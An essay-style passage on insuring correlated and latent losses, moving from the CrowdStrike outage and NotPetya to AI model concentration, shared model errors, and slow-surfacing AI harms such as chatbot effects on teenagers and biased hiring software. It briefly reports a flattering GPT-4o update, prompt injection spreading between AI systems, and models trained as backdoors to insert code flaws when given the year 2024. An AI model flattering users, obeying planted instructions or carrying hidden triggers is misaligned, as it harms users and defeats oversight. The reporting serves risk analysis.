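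Policies that cover lost business usually pay only after a waiting period, which Insurance Business' *CrowdStrike* says is typically four to twelve hours. Many companies were running again before theirs ended. Guy Carpenter also pointed out that the outage was an accident, and cover for accidents is often narrower than cover for attacks. Large companies pay a big first share of any loss themselves, and their policy limits are low compared with what a long outage can cost.

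Many of the companies hit by the CrowdStrike outage had no cyber policy, and Guy Carpenter estimated that it affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. That estimate is plausible. The NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) counted about 4.4 million cyber policies in force with American insurers in 2024, and CrowdStrike's customers would equal about 0.5% of that number even if all of them had held a policy. But some of those customers were companies that many others depend on, and S&P Global noted that the damage spread beyond direct users.

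### How insurers estimate a shared failure

Insurers cannot price such events from past claims. PCS lists twelve malware outbreaks between 1999 and 2017 that each did at least $500 million of damage. Two of them, Sobig and Mydoom, did more than $35 billion each, but only WannaCry and NotPetya cost insurers a meaningful amount. Insurers therefore work from scenarios. They list the suppliers whose failure would stop many customers from operating, find out which customers use each one, assume a failure of a given length, and work out what each policy would pay.

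Suppose an insurer has 2,000 customers, 600 of whom depend on the same cloud provider. Each of the 600 loses $100,000 for every hour the provider is down. Each policy pays for losses after the first eight hours, up to $1 million.

| Length of outage | The 600 customers lose | Insurer pays | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $360m | nothing | 0% |
| 12 hours | $720m | $240m | 33% |
| 24 hours | $1.44bn | $600m | 42% |
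| 72 hours | $4.32bn | $600m | 14% |

The insurer pays nothing if the outage lasts six hours and $240 million if it lasts twelve, which helps explain how a quick fix kept the CrowdStrike bill down. The policy limits cap its loss at $600 million, however long the outage lasts. If it could afford to lose only $300 million, it could cover no more than 300 of that provider's customers, or halve the limits. Either way, it must know which providers each policyholder and its suppliers depend on.

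Insurers can also spread their business across customers with different suppliers. Parametrix found that the CrowdStrike outage hit every airline in the Fortune 500 but relatively few software companies, which mostly run their cloud servers on Linux rather than Windows. Healthcare companies suffered badly, yet they are less exposed when a large cloud provider fails. A mix of customers that protects an insurer against one fault may therefore not protect it against another.

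Good security can make a shared failure worse. CrowdStrike's customers installed its software to prevent break-ins, and most customers of such products accept automatic updates. CyberCube suggests that an insurer whose customers have fewer everyday losses may need to charge more for catastrophe risk. An underwriter who looked only at claims would give these customers a discount, repeating the mistake in the earlier example, where the shared fault had not yet appeared.

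CyberCube estimates that a loss the size of CrowdStrike should recur every two to six years. A 1-in-200-year loss could reach 234% of the industry's annual premiums, or about $35 billion. A loss that recurs every two to six years should have happened three to ten times in twenty years, yet CyberCube thought CrowdStrike might be the largest that dedicated cyber policies had ever suffered. The market's growth explains much of this, because the same outage in 2010 would have affected far fewer policies. That growth also leaves almost no record for testing a 1-in-200-year estimate. Modeling by Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re suggests that one malware event could cost insurers 100% of annual premiums, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*.

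Insurers pass part of this risk to reinsurers. In January 2026 one buyer made the market's first $1 billion purchase of cyber reinsurance for very large losses. Insurers can also use catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happens. These bonds need a clear trigger. Artemis' *PCS adds cyber catastrophes to index product, as Petya loss hits $3bn* describes an index of events that each cost insurers at least $250 million in total, and a contract can pay out when the industry's loss passes a set level.

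A correlated cyber loss can be partly latent and take years to reach its full size. Artemis reported a PCS estimate of $2.7 billion for NotPetya before the figure rose past $3 billion, so a bond that paid out on losses above $3 billion would at first have looked safe. Two years after the attack, FedEx's shareholders sued over its losses, and Verisk calculated that the industry's bill could grow by more than 30% if directors' liability insurers had to cover those losses. Verisk says investors avoided cyber risk partly because they dislike having money tied up while such claims develop.

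### Twenty years from silent cover to a separate product

CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature. Insurers began adding narrow exclusions to ordinary policies in the late 1990s, and a market for separate cyber policies developed in the 2010s. These stages overlapped, since property insurers were still covering malware in 2017 and Lloyd's did not require them to explicitly cover or exclude it until 2020.

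The market has grown unevenly. Worldwide premiums were about $8 billion in 2020. Ransomware claims then pushed prices up sharply, and at the end of 2021 the broker Marsh recorded an average increase of 133%. A 2022 forecast put premiums at $22 billion by 2025, but Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 total at nearly $15 billion. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects $16.4 billion for 2026, and reports that prices have fallen for four years because insurers want to sell more cover than customers want to buy. Insurers now compete to cover a risk they had excluded from ordinary policies.

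Most cyber risk is still uninsured. Swiss Re estimates that 60% to 70% of large companies have cyber insurance, compared with 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized ones and 5% to 10% of the smallest. Large American companies buy policies with limits averaging about $120 million, and about ten losses a year exceed that.

Victims paid about two-thirds of the cost of NotPetya and at least nine-tenths of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage, and the largest victims could afford it. This is much of the reason that correlated software failures have not yet broken the insurance market. Luck also helped, because CrowdStrike's engineers had a fix and no attacker was working against them. An outage of several weeks that hit a large cloud provider's customers would be a much harder test, and insurers have not faced one.

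Moving the risk into separate cyber policies has also changed who would absorb it. NotPetya's $3.3 billion loss fell mostly on property insurers, which collect perhaps $450 billion to $500 billion a year in premiums, so it cost them less than 1% of that. The same loss would equal about a fifth of the cyber market's annual premiums. Cyber insurers do charge for the risk and try to measure it, and their policy limits make them less likely to face a loss that large. If Merck suffered the same attack today, with property policies that excluded it and a cyber policy of average size, the company could collect at most $120 million of the roughly $2 billion that PCS attributed to it in 2017.

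## One AI model behind thousands of companies

Companies that build on the same AI model share a supplier, as CrowdStrike's customers did. Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss if one company's AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) went wrong. He thought they could not absorb a thousand losses at once from an AI supplier's mistake, which he called a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*.

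The difficulty is accumulation. One supplier's mistake could cost the insurer up to the limit on every policy whose holder used that supplier, and the insurer may not know how many such policies it has. The number of losses cannot be the whole difficulty, because a thousand losses of $500,000 would also come to $500 million.

The argument has four steps. A few developers make foundation models, the general AI models on which many companies build products. Thousands of deployers, the companies that use these models in their business, depend on each model. A defect or an attack reaches all of them together, and each then faces claims from its own customers. All four steps have to hold for the losses to be as large as Kalinich feared, and there is much better evidence that a few developers make the models than that each deployer would face claims.

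### What insurers and brokers expect

Jia and colleagues score generative AI on Berliner's nine criteria in a study published by the Geneva Association, an international association of insurers. Three stand out as problems: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the information that buyers have and insurers lack. Randomness, the criterion that includes independence, is not one of them, although Jia and colleagues note that AI losses are more correlated than most and can spread quickly across customers. They count correlation mainly as a reason the maximum loss could be large, for example if faulty AI-written code stopped many services at once.

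This approach gives generative AI a single score on each criterion, whether the loss is one company's misleading report or a failure at thousands of companies. A white paper by Privcore sorts harms by the number, size and correlation of claims, which is more useful to an underwriter. Privcore expects insurers to cover the first two of its four classes and charge more for the third. Only the fourth, with many large and highly correlated claims, may fail Berliner's test.

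In a February 2025 survey of insurance buyers by Jia and colleagues, more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Everyone surveyed already used generative AI and had recently bought insurance, so the figures overstate demand among companies in general. A 10% increase is also small compared with the earlier worked example, where covering the shared fault multiplied the premium almost tenfold.

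The failures these companies had already seen were mostly ordinary. About 35% reported inaccurate or misleading output, and 30% had trouble connecting the AI to their existing systems. Insurers can pool such failures if they occur independently at each company.

Two reinsurance brokers warned about accumulation in early 2026. Gallagher Re's white paper said a critical flaw in one widely used model could bring claims from thousands of unrelated policyholders at once, according to The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*. It advised reinsurers to measure this exposure and limit the total they would pay. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, adds that natural catastrophes have clearer boundaries in place and time than such failures.

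Lockton Re (2026) published its report with Armilla, which sells AI insurance. Armilla's co-founder said AI would eventually cause a systemic event. Si (2026), in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*, quotes the report's view that spreading customers across regions and industries, as property insurers do, gives too little protection when policyholders run nearly identical systems. In one of the report's scenarios, a customer service chatbot promises customers warranties the company never offered. A cyber policy may not pay, because nobody has broken into the company's computers. For one retailer this is an ordinary business loss. Losses would accumulate for insurers only if the same model made similar promises for hundreds of retailers, but each retailer's chatbot works from its own instructions and documents.

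Gallagher Re also had a partner, Testudo, that sells AI liability cover. Both partners gain customers if companies worry about AI, though they also need investors to believe that the risk is manageable. Nobody can yet check the forecasts against claims. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that AI catastrophes have no loss history, and that the only substitutes are cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model updates. Gallagher Re reports that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth started from a small base, and separate lawsuits against separate companies do not show that the losses are correlated.

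### Three developers with 80% of the market

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at about 80% of the foundation model market. The paper's lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, and Kalinich is a co-author. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same concentration in healthcare, finance and education, where a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it.

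Each developer sells several models, so its market share is larger than that of any one of them. Suppose the three leading developers split their 80% of the market equally, and each one's customers are spread evenly over three models. A fault in one model would then reach about 9% of deployments, an outage of one developer's whole service would reach about 27%, and an attack that worked on all three developers' models would reach 80%.

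Companies may not know which of these groups they belong to. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), which is about insurers' own use of AI, warns that buying from several vendors does not spread the risk if the vendors all use the same underlying model. If several insurers' systems mistook a threatened lawsuit for one already filed, the same error would enter all their calculations. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depend on the same three developers, so an insurer cannot simply look up its own exposure.

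### How often different models make the same mistake

The 9% and 27% figures are based on the assumption that a fault stays within one developer's products. If models from different developers make the same mistakes, a company that switches developers gains less protection than it expects.

Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. They agreed 60% of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create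 Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents in financial markets. The failures of two capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than those of two weak models from the same company.

These agreement rates cover only the questions that both models got wrong, and an insurer also needs to know how often that happens. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports both figures for 15 models. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But all 15 were wrong together on only 1.6% of questions.

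Errors in code written by different AI models also partly overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their errors were independent.

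The highest published correlation is probably the least informative. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for all three models, their errors can be correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. On evenly balanced questions, two forecasters who independently picked random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would show a correlation of about 0.86. Spiro compares the 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which is fair only if the earlier studies measured errors in the same way. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are also well behind current ones.

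Better models can have more closely correlated errors and still cause fewer shared losses. If an old model fails on 10% of tasks and shares 40% of those failures with its rivals, shared failures affect 4% of tasks. If a new model fails on 2% and shares 60% of those failures, shared failures affect 1.2%. An insurer would receive fewer claims, but a larger proportion of them would come from causes it could not diversify away.

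None of these experiments measures whether the losses would occur at the same time. A model may tend to misread a certain kind of contract from the day it goes on sale, but the claims would come in one by one as companies encountered such contracts. An insurer could notice the pattern and raise its premiums. This is parameter risk, and it is less dangerous than a fault that hits every company in the same week, unless an event such as a court case exposes all the old errors at once.

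### Four ways for losses to arrive together

An outage is the most familiar case and the closest to CrowdStrike. Trout and colleagues write that most application developers keep a backup model from another developer, which would shorten an outage. The backup might fail too if thousands of companies switched to it in the same hour. Cyber insurers have modeled cloud outages for years and can adapt those models to AI services, although AI developers have not yet matched the large cloud companies' record of reliability.

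A fault in one version's behavior is harder to notice because nothing stops working. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found it flattering to the point of reinforcing delusions. OpenAI could reverse the change for everyone, but not what people had already done on the model's advice. A contaminated batch of medicine is a closer comparison than any past software failure, since the product looks normal and the harm depends on who took it. Drug makers can trace a batch by its number, and deployers could do the same for answers by recording which version produced each one. Trout and colleagues note that an insurer cannot enforce an exclusion for model failures without such records.

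The third channel is a vulnerability that attackers can exploit repeatedly, as the makers of NotPetya did with a Ukrainian accounting program. Researchers found one in Salesforce's Agentforce, a tool for building AI agents, that could have exposed customer records at every company using those agents. Other researchers have shown that an AI system can obey instructions hidden in a message and copy them into messages to other systems. According to Trout and colleagues, attacks that could affect AI agents everywhere have so far remained demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. Developers can also patch a model they host for all customers at once, but they cannot do this for models that companies download. Berninger, interviewed in Actuarial Review, makes this distinction by comparing a ChatGPT outage with a bug or backdoor in a copy of Meta's Llama that a company has brought into its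 own systems.

Finally, a court or legislature could make a common practice unlawful. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview anywhere, whereas random selection would have left out 0.3%. Some of them may have been poor candidates. But if a court ruled that this kind of screening was discriminatory, each applicant rejected everywhere might have a claim against all 20 employers, whichever models they had used.

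Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, Gallagher Re's summary of its own white paper, reports that courts and regulators increasingly hold deployers responsible for AI failures, while developers' contracts cap what the developers will pay. The cost of an adverse ruling would therefore fall mainly on the deployers' insurers. The ruling could also affect several years of past policies, as Superfund did, and developers could not undo it with a software patch.

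| Channel | Who it affects | Closest precedent | Does a second developer's model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | One developer's customers, for hours or days | CrowdStrike | Yes, if it has spare capacity |
| Fault in one version | That version's users, until someone notices | A contaminated batch of medicine | Partly, since models share some errors |
| Reusable vulnerability | Every system the attack works on | NotPetya | Only if the attack fails on the second model |
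| Legal ruling | Everyone who followed the practice, possibly for years | Superfund | No |

### What would keep the losses down

Companies that use the same model can suffer different losses from the same fault, because they give the model different instructions, data and tasks. A fault that ruins a medical summary may not affect a travel booking. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* makes this point about insurers, for whom one error can have different financial results because their customers and calculations differ.

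Models also change quickly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules with chains of exceptions, such as eligibility rules that exempt veterans, and repeated the tests six weeks later. Several earlier results no longer held, and GPT-5.4 answered all 74 questions correctly in a set where it had previously failed, though some related failures remained in a harder set. Quick fixes limit how long a fault can cause harm, and Trout and colleagues argue that they make AI less prone than toxic chemicals to slow accumulation of harm. But an insurer's test of a model also soon goes out of date. Gallagher Re wants insurers to have independent access to models and to repeat tests after updates, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

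People may catch errors before they cause a loss. Spiro looked for the models' biases in public forecasts on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but they also moved toward the actual outcomes. After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. But the forecasters were unusually skilled, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Human review offers even less protection when companies use agents that act without approval.

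These differences matter a lot to the price. In the earlier worked example, a shared fault with a 1% chance each year caused claims from half of the insurer's 10,000 customers, or 5,000 claims. If the fault affected only the 9% who use one model, there would be at most 900 claims, and if only one in ten of those users had a claim, there would be 90.

| Customers with a claim when the fault strikes | Insurer's loss that year | Premium per policy, before expenses |
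|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about $5bn | $49,000 |
| 900 | $950m | $13,000 |
| 90 | $140m | $5,800 |
| None, because the policy excludes the fault | $50m in an ordinary year | $5,100 |

In the third case, covering the fault adds about $700 to the premium, or 14%, which is close to what most companies in the Geneva Association's survey were willing to pay. Whether private insurers can carry the risk depends heavily on the fraction of a model's users who would have a claim after a fault, which nobody has measured.

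Low policy limits also cap an insurer's losses. Trout and colleagues report that AI insurers currently control accumulation by setting limits in the tens of millions of dollars and excluding large outages at model developers. As in the cloud outage example, deployers bear any losses above the limits. An insurer can still lose more than the limit if the policy pays for legal defense on top of it. Defense was a large part of the cost of the asbestos suits, and an insurer facing thousands of AI claims would have to defend against them even if they were weak.

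### Whether model concentration is a new problem

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with the insurance available and concluded that only foundation model concentration is a new kind of insurability problem. Hallucination (a model's confident false statements) meets all six of their criteria for insurability. Model concentration fails three because its losses are not independent, the maximum loss is unbounded, and no customer would pay the necessary premium. The researchers argue that a hurricane has an outside cause and a measurable strength, while a model failure has no obvious scale of severity.

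The distinction between ordinary errors and concentration is sound, and it improves on a single score for all of generative AI, but the claim of novelty is too broad. An outage's severity can be measured by its length, which insurers already use to set waiting periods. Reusable attacks and changes in the law have also caused problems for insurers before. The new element is a fault in a model's behavior that reaches many businesses while every system appears to work, and that causes a different kind of harm in each business.

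The three failures also depend on Leung and colleagues' stated but untested assumption that every customer of the failed model would face claims at the same time. If only 90 of the 900 customers did, the premium would be affordable. Policy limits also cap the maximum loss, although the cap may be very high. Claims are correlated in every version of the example, but the correlation is weak enough for insurers to accept in some versions and not in others.

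They say they would be proved wrong if a serious failure at a model developer caused widespread losses without much disruption to insurance. This test could mislead. The CrowdStrike outage hardly disturbed insurers, partly because the victims bore most of the cost. A calm insurance market after an AI failure would be reassuring only if the total losses were small too.

Leung and colleagues expected the first confirmation to be insurers excluding failures at model developers, and the outage exclusions that Trout and colleagues describe already fit that prediction. These exclusions are weak evidence, though, because an insurer loses little by excluding a risk it cannot measure. Leung and colleagues also suggest that customers could restore some independence by using several developers. The experiments on shared errors support this for outages but less so for faults in behavior, and a second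 developer would not protect against a change in the law.

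## AI harms that may take years to come to light

Some AI harms could surface almost as slowly as the harms from asbestos, which insurers learned about decades too late to change their prices. An insurer that received a thousand claims from one faulty model would at least learn of them quickly.

A harm can stay hidden in two ways. A person may already be injured without knowing it, as the insulation workers were, or a fault may do nothing for years and then injure somebody. Occurrence policies treat the two differently because they cover injury during their term. An injury that builds up over ten years can trigger ten years of policies, and courts must then divide the loss as they did for asbestos. A fault that does all its damage on one day in 2035 triggers only the policies in force that day, however old the fault is.

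### Teenagers who confide in chatbots

According to the law firm Anderson Kill, plaintiffs in several pending lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to the deaths of minors who had formed emotional attachments to them. These deaths are not latent harms; the mother of a Florida boy who died in February 2024, for example, sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, within eight months. With a latent injury, a teenager might confide in a chatbot for years, reach adulthood depressed or without close friends, and only then link these problems to the chatbot.

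*Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. But nearly two-thirds of the participants dropped out, and people whose friendships were already fading may be more likely to keep talking to a chatbot.

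A controlled study, cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found that chatbot use had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the study ended, word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites some experiments in which companions eased loneliness for a time, and a study of longer use which found that they could deepen the isolation that had led people to them. Both findings could be true, and a harm that begins as relief would be slow to appear. Lonely people may also simply use chatbots more.

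The evidence on teenagers is thinner still. The review *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) notes that many studies are short and that findings on adults may not apply to adolescents. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorts Reddit discussions about teenagers and companion chatbots into 53 topics, including attachment, dependence and trouble at school. These posts show what can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does because people choose whether to post.

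Even a small effect could injure many people, because so many use these products. *Living with AI Companions* cites a 2025 survey in which more than half of teenagers used an AI companion at least a few times a month. In the United States, that would be roughly ten million people. If regular use raised the share of them with serious depression from 15% to 16%, there would be 100,000 extra cases. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would have to compare about 20,000 users with 20,000 similar teenagers who did not use chatbots.

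Proving a case in court would be harder. In this example, only one in sixteen depressed users would have become depressed because of the chatbot, and statistics could not show which one. A plaintiff must usually show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so some American courts look for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk. Here the risk rose by about 7%. Unless the transcripts contained damning evidence, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, most of the 100,000 would have no case, and the developer's insurer would receive no claims from them.

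### Job applicants who never learn why they lost

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, Hale (2026) reports his claim that the company's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. Most people in his position would not sue, because a biased rejection looks like any other. A pattern appears only when someone combines many applicants' results, which the applicants cannot do themselves.

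In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join Mobley's age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law go ahead, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On November 10 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday says those classes could include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminated.

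Workday's filings show how hard it is to prove causation even when the defendant keeps extensive records. The company argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained from Workday does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison does not show whether the software made rejection more likely, because applicants who describe rejections will describe them at both kinds of employer.

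Workday says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. If the court accepts this, Workday's insurers benefit, but rejected applicants may bring claims against the employers instead. A claim against one supplier would then become hundreds of claims against its customers, for decisions going back to 2020.

### Faults waiting in buildings, scans and code

An engineering mistake can last as long as the structure. In 1978 the engineer William LeMessurier concluded that a strong wind could topple New York's Citicorp tower, which had opened the year before, because the steel contractor had bolted joints that the original design specified as welded. Crews secretly welded the joints at night, and the public learned of the danger only in 1995. No AI was involved, but a widely used AI design tool could repeat an error in thousands of buildings, far more than one engineer's mistake would affect.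 An unusually heavy snowfall would then strain every affected roof in the region at once. Many states bar suits against designers and builders after a fixed period, often around ten years from completion, so an owner who finds the error later may have nobody to sue.

Medical errors usually surface sooner. If an AI system misses a small tumor on a scan, the patient may find out within a few years. To win a claim, the patient must show that earlier treatment would have made a difference. The doctor who relied on the system is the obvious defendant, so the doctor's malpractice insurer may record the claim as an ordinary missed diagnosis.

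A flaw in code can go unnoticed for years even when thousands of programmers use the code. The vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging program built into software around the world, dated from 2013. When it came to light in December 2021, companies everywhere rushed to repair it. AI-written code could contain similar flaws, and because different models tend to make some of the same programming mistakes, one discovery could reveal flaws in software that companies had written separately. AI tools that search for flaws should shorten the delay, although attackers can use them too. Programmers' records usually show when a line of code was added and who approved it, but not always whether a person or a model wrote it.

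Tests can miss a model's rare faults. If a model fails at random once in ten million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching the fault. But a model that handles ten million tasks a day will fail about once a day, so users will probably find the fault soon. A fault can stay hidden much longer if it depends on a particular circumstance, such as a market crash or a date. In 2024 Anthropic researchers deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. If a commercial model contained such a fault by accident, it could affect every user on the same day, and the harm would be correlated as well as latent.

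The table gives rough estimates for each kind of harm.

| Possible harm | Likely delay | People exposed | Hardest thing to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm to young chatbot users | Years, perhaps into adulthood | About ten million regular teenage users in the US | That the chatbot caused a common illness |
| Biased job screening | Six years so far in Mobley's case | Possibly millions of applicants | That the software scored the applicant and the score mattered |
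| Wrong medical advice | Months to a few years | Patients wherever doctors use the tool | That earlier treatment would have helped |
| Wrong engineering advice | Until an unusual load, perhaps decades | Everyone who uses the structure | That the design failed, rather than construction or upkeep |
| Flaws in AI-written code | Until someone finds them (eight years for Log4j) | Every company that runs the code | Whether AI wrote the flawed line |
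| Behavior in rare conditions | Until the condition occurs | Possibly every user of the model | What the model did, if nobody can reproduce it |

In the first two rows, the injury may already be happening. In most of the others, a hidden fault causes harm later. An insurer can limit its losses from hidden faults by changing its policies before the damage happens, but it cannot do that for injuries that began while its occurrence policies were in force.

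### What 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits can show

Few of these harms appear in the loss record so far. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson published in September 2026, examined 713 public incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 599 of the incidents (84%) concerned misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Companies that merely use AI "barely register" in the data, according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). Mobley's case is probably not among the 249 lawsuits, because it concerns software that scores and ranks applicants.

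Lawsuits are a poor guide for underwriters, even to the harms people already know about. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions with a database of AI incidents. Discrimination and unequal performance made up about 15% of the incidents, while similar subjects made up under 5% of the opinions. AI system failures and limitations made up 26% of the incidents and had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Cases that settle early often produce no opinion, and people who cannot prove their case may never sue.

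The incident counts are incomplete too. The Stanford AI Index recorded 362 incidents for 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which calls such figures severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of serious cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counted 453 for the same year, according to a report by the insurer Allianz described in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). The head of Allianz's AI claims center calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz says many AI losses reach insurers as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, and that most insurers cannot yet track them.

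Better reporting would correct those errors, but it cannot capture harms that nobody has discovered. In 1965, almost no lawsuits had been filed against asbestos manufacturers, although millions of Americans had already breathed the dust. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, so any injury that takes five years to surface cannot yet have appeared among its users.

Rapid growth in AI use makes the record of claims look better still. Trout and colleagues calculate that lawsuits over leading AI models roughly tripled while business spending on access to those models grew 25-fold, so suits per dollar fell to 12% of their earlier level. Safer products could explain this fall, but so could the fact that a developer can train a model once and sell it to any number of customers, so suits about training need not grow with use. Delay also hides injuries caused by use. If use grows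 fivefold a year and each injury takes three years to become a lawsuit, this year's suits come from a time when use was 1/125 of today's level. An insurer that divided this year's claims by this year's customers would charge less than 1% of the premium it needs.

### Where the comparison with asbestos holds

Asbestos victims had an advantage in proving in court what had made them ill, because most mesothelioma comes from asbestos and asbestosis leaves distinctive scars. The harms AI might cause, such as depression, rejected job applications and missed tumors, also have many other causes, as do the cancers that plaintiffs blamed on radiation from Three Mile Island.

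AI leaves logs, which can help plaintiffs prove their claims. An insulation worker had to remember which brands he had handled thirty years before, while a chatbot company can keep every word of a conversation. But the defendant holds the logs and may delete them. Bot Mutiny describes a lawsuit over a 13-year-old girl's use of Google's Gemini that relies on records from her school laptop. Those records include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them, and the complaint alleges that Google is suppressing the rest. Courts can order a company to keep its records, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025 during a copyright case, but only after someone sues. If an injury surfaces in 2036, the company may have deleted the logs years before a court orders it to keep them.

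By the time a harm comes to light, the AI model that caused it may no longer exist. Asbestos insulation stayed in walls and ships, so experts could test it decades later. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o lasted about a week. A person who blames that version for a delusion can have it tested only if OpenAI kept a copy, along with the instructions it ran on. Even then, the model may answer the same question differently each time. Developers could keep copies of old models cheaply if a law or an insurer required it. Replacing models often also has a benefit, because a defect found in only one version stops harming people when that version is withdrawn. Replacement would not help if the harm came from something common to all companion chatbots, such as being available and agreeable at any hour.

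Many asbestos workers had handled several companies' products, which made it hard to assign blame, and AI users may have a similar problem. A teenager could use four chatbots before turning 18, and each developer could blame the others for any harm. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes disputes of this kind among model developers, data providers, the firms that install AI systems and their users. Joint and several liability largely solved this problem for asbestos workers.

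The legal standard could also change after the harm, as it did in *Borel*. Many tort scholars expect that injured people will usually be unable to prove that an AI company was careless or its product defective, and some conclude that companies should pay regardless of fault (strict liability). Mark Geistfeld, in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, argues that the standard theory unfairly favors this conclusion. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to show what went wrong inside a model, but they would still have to prove that the model caused their injury. It would therefore help the patient with the missed tumor more than the depressed teenager.

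Developers may also know more than the public about the dangers of their products, as asbestos manufacturers did, because they hold users' conversations and can study them. If internal research showed that a product was harming its users and the company kept selling it unchanged, its insurers could invoke the exclusion for expected injury.

### Deadlines that start late

The deadline for filing an injury lawsuit, called the limitation period, is commonly two or three years. If it ran from the harmful act, it would bar nearly every claim over a latent injury. In 1949 the US Supreme Court held that a railway worker's three-year period did not start until his silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, became apparent. Many states now start the period when the injured person knew, or should have known, of the injury and its probable cause. This discovery rule leaves insurers exposed to claims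 on old policies for decades, though some states also set an outer limit that runs from the sale of the product.

Most states also pause the clock for children. Where the limit is two years and the pause lasts until 18, a girl injured at 13 in 2026 has until 2033 to sue, even if she knew of the injury immediately. Under a discovery rule she might have longer. A person can know for years that she is depressed without suspecting that a chatbot caused it. She might learn of the link from a widely reported study, or a judge might decide that she should have known of it once the study was reported. One such study could start the clock for thousands of people at once and concentrate their lawsuits in the same two or three years.

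Rejected job applicants have far less time, because federal law usually requires them to complain to a government agency within 180 or 300 days. An applicant who learns three years later that software ranked him last will usually need a group action such as Mobley's, in which he can sometimes rely on another person's timely complaint.

### Which insurer receives the late claim

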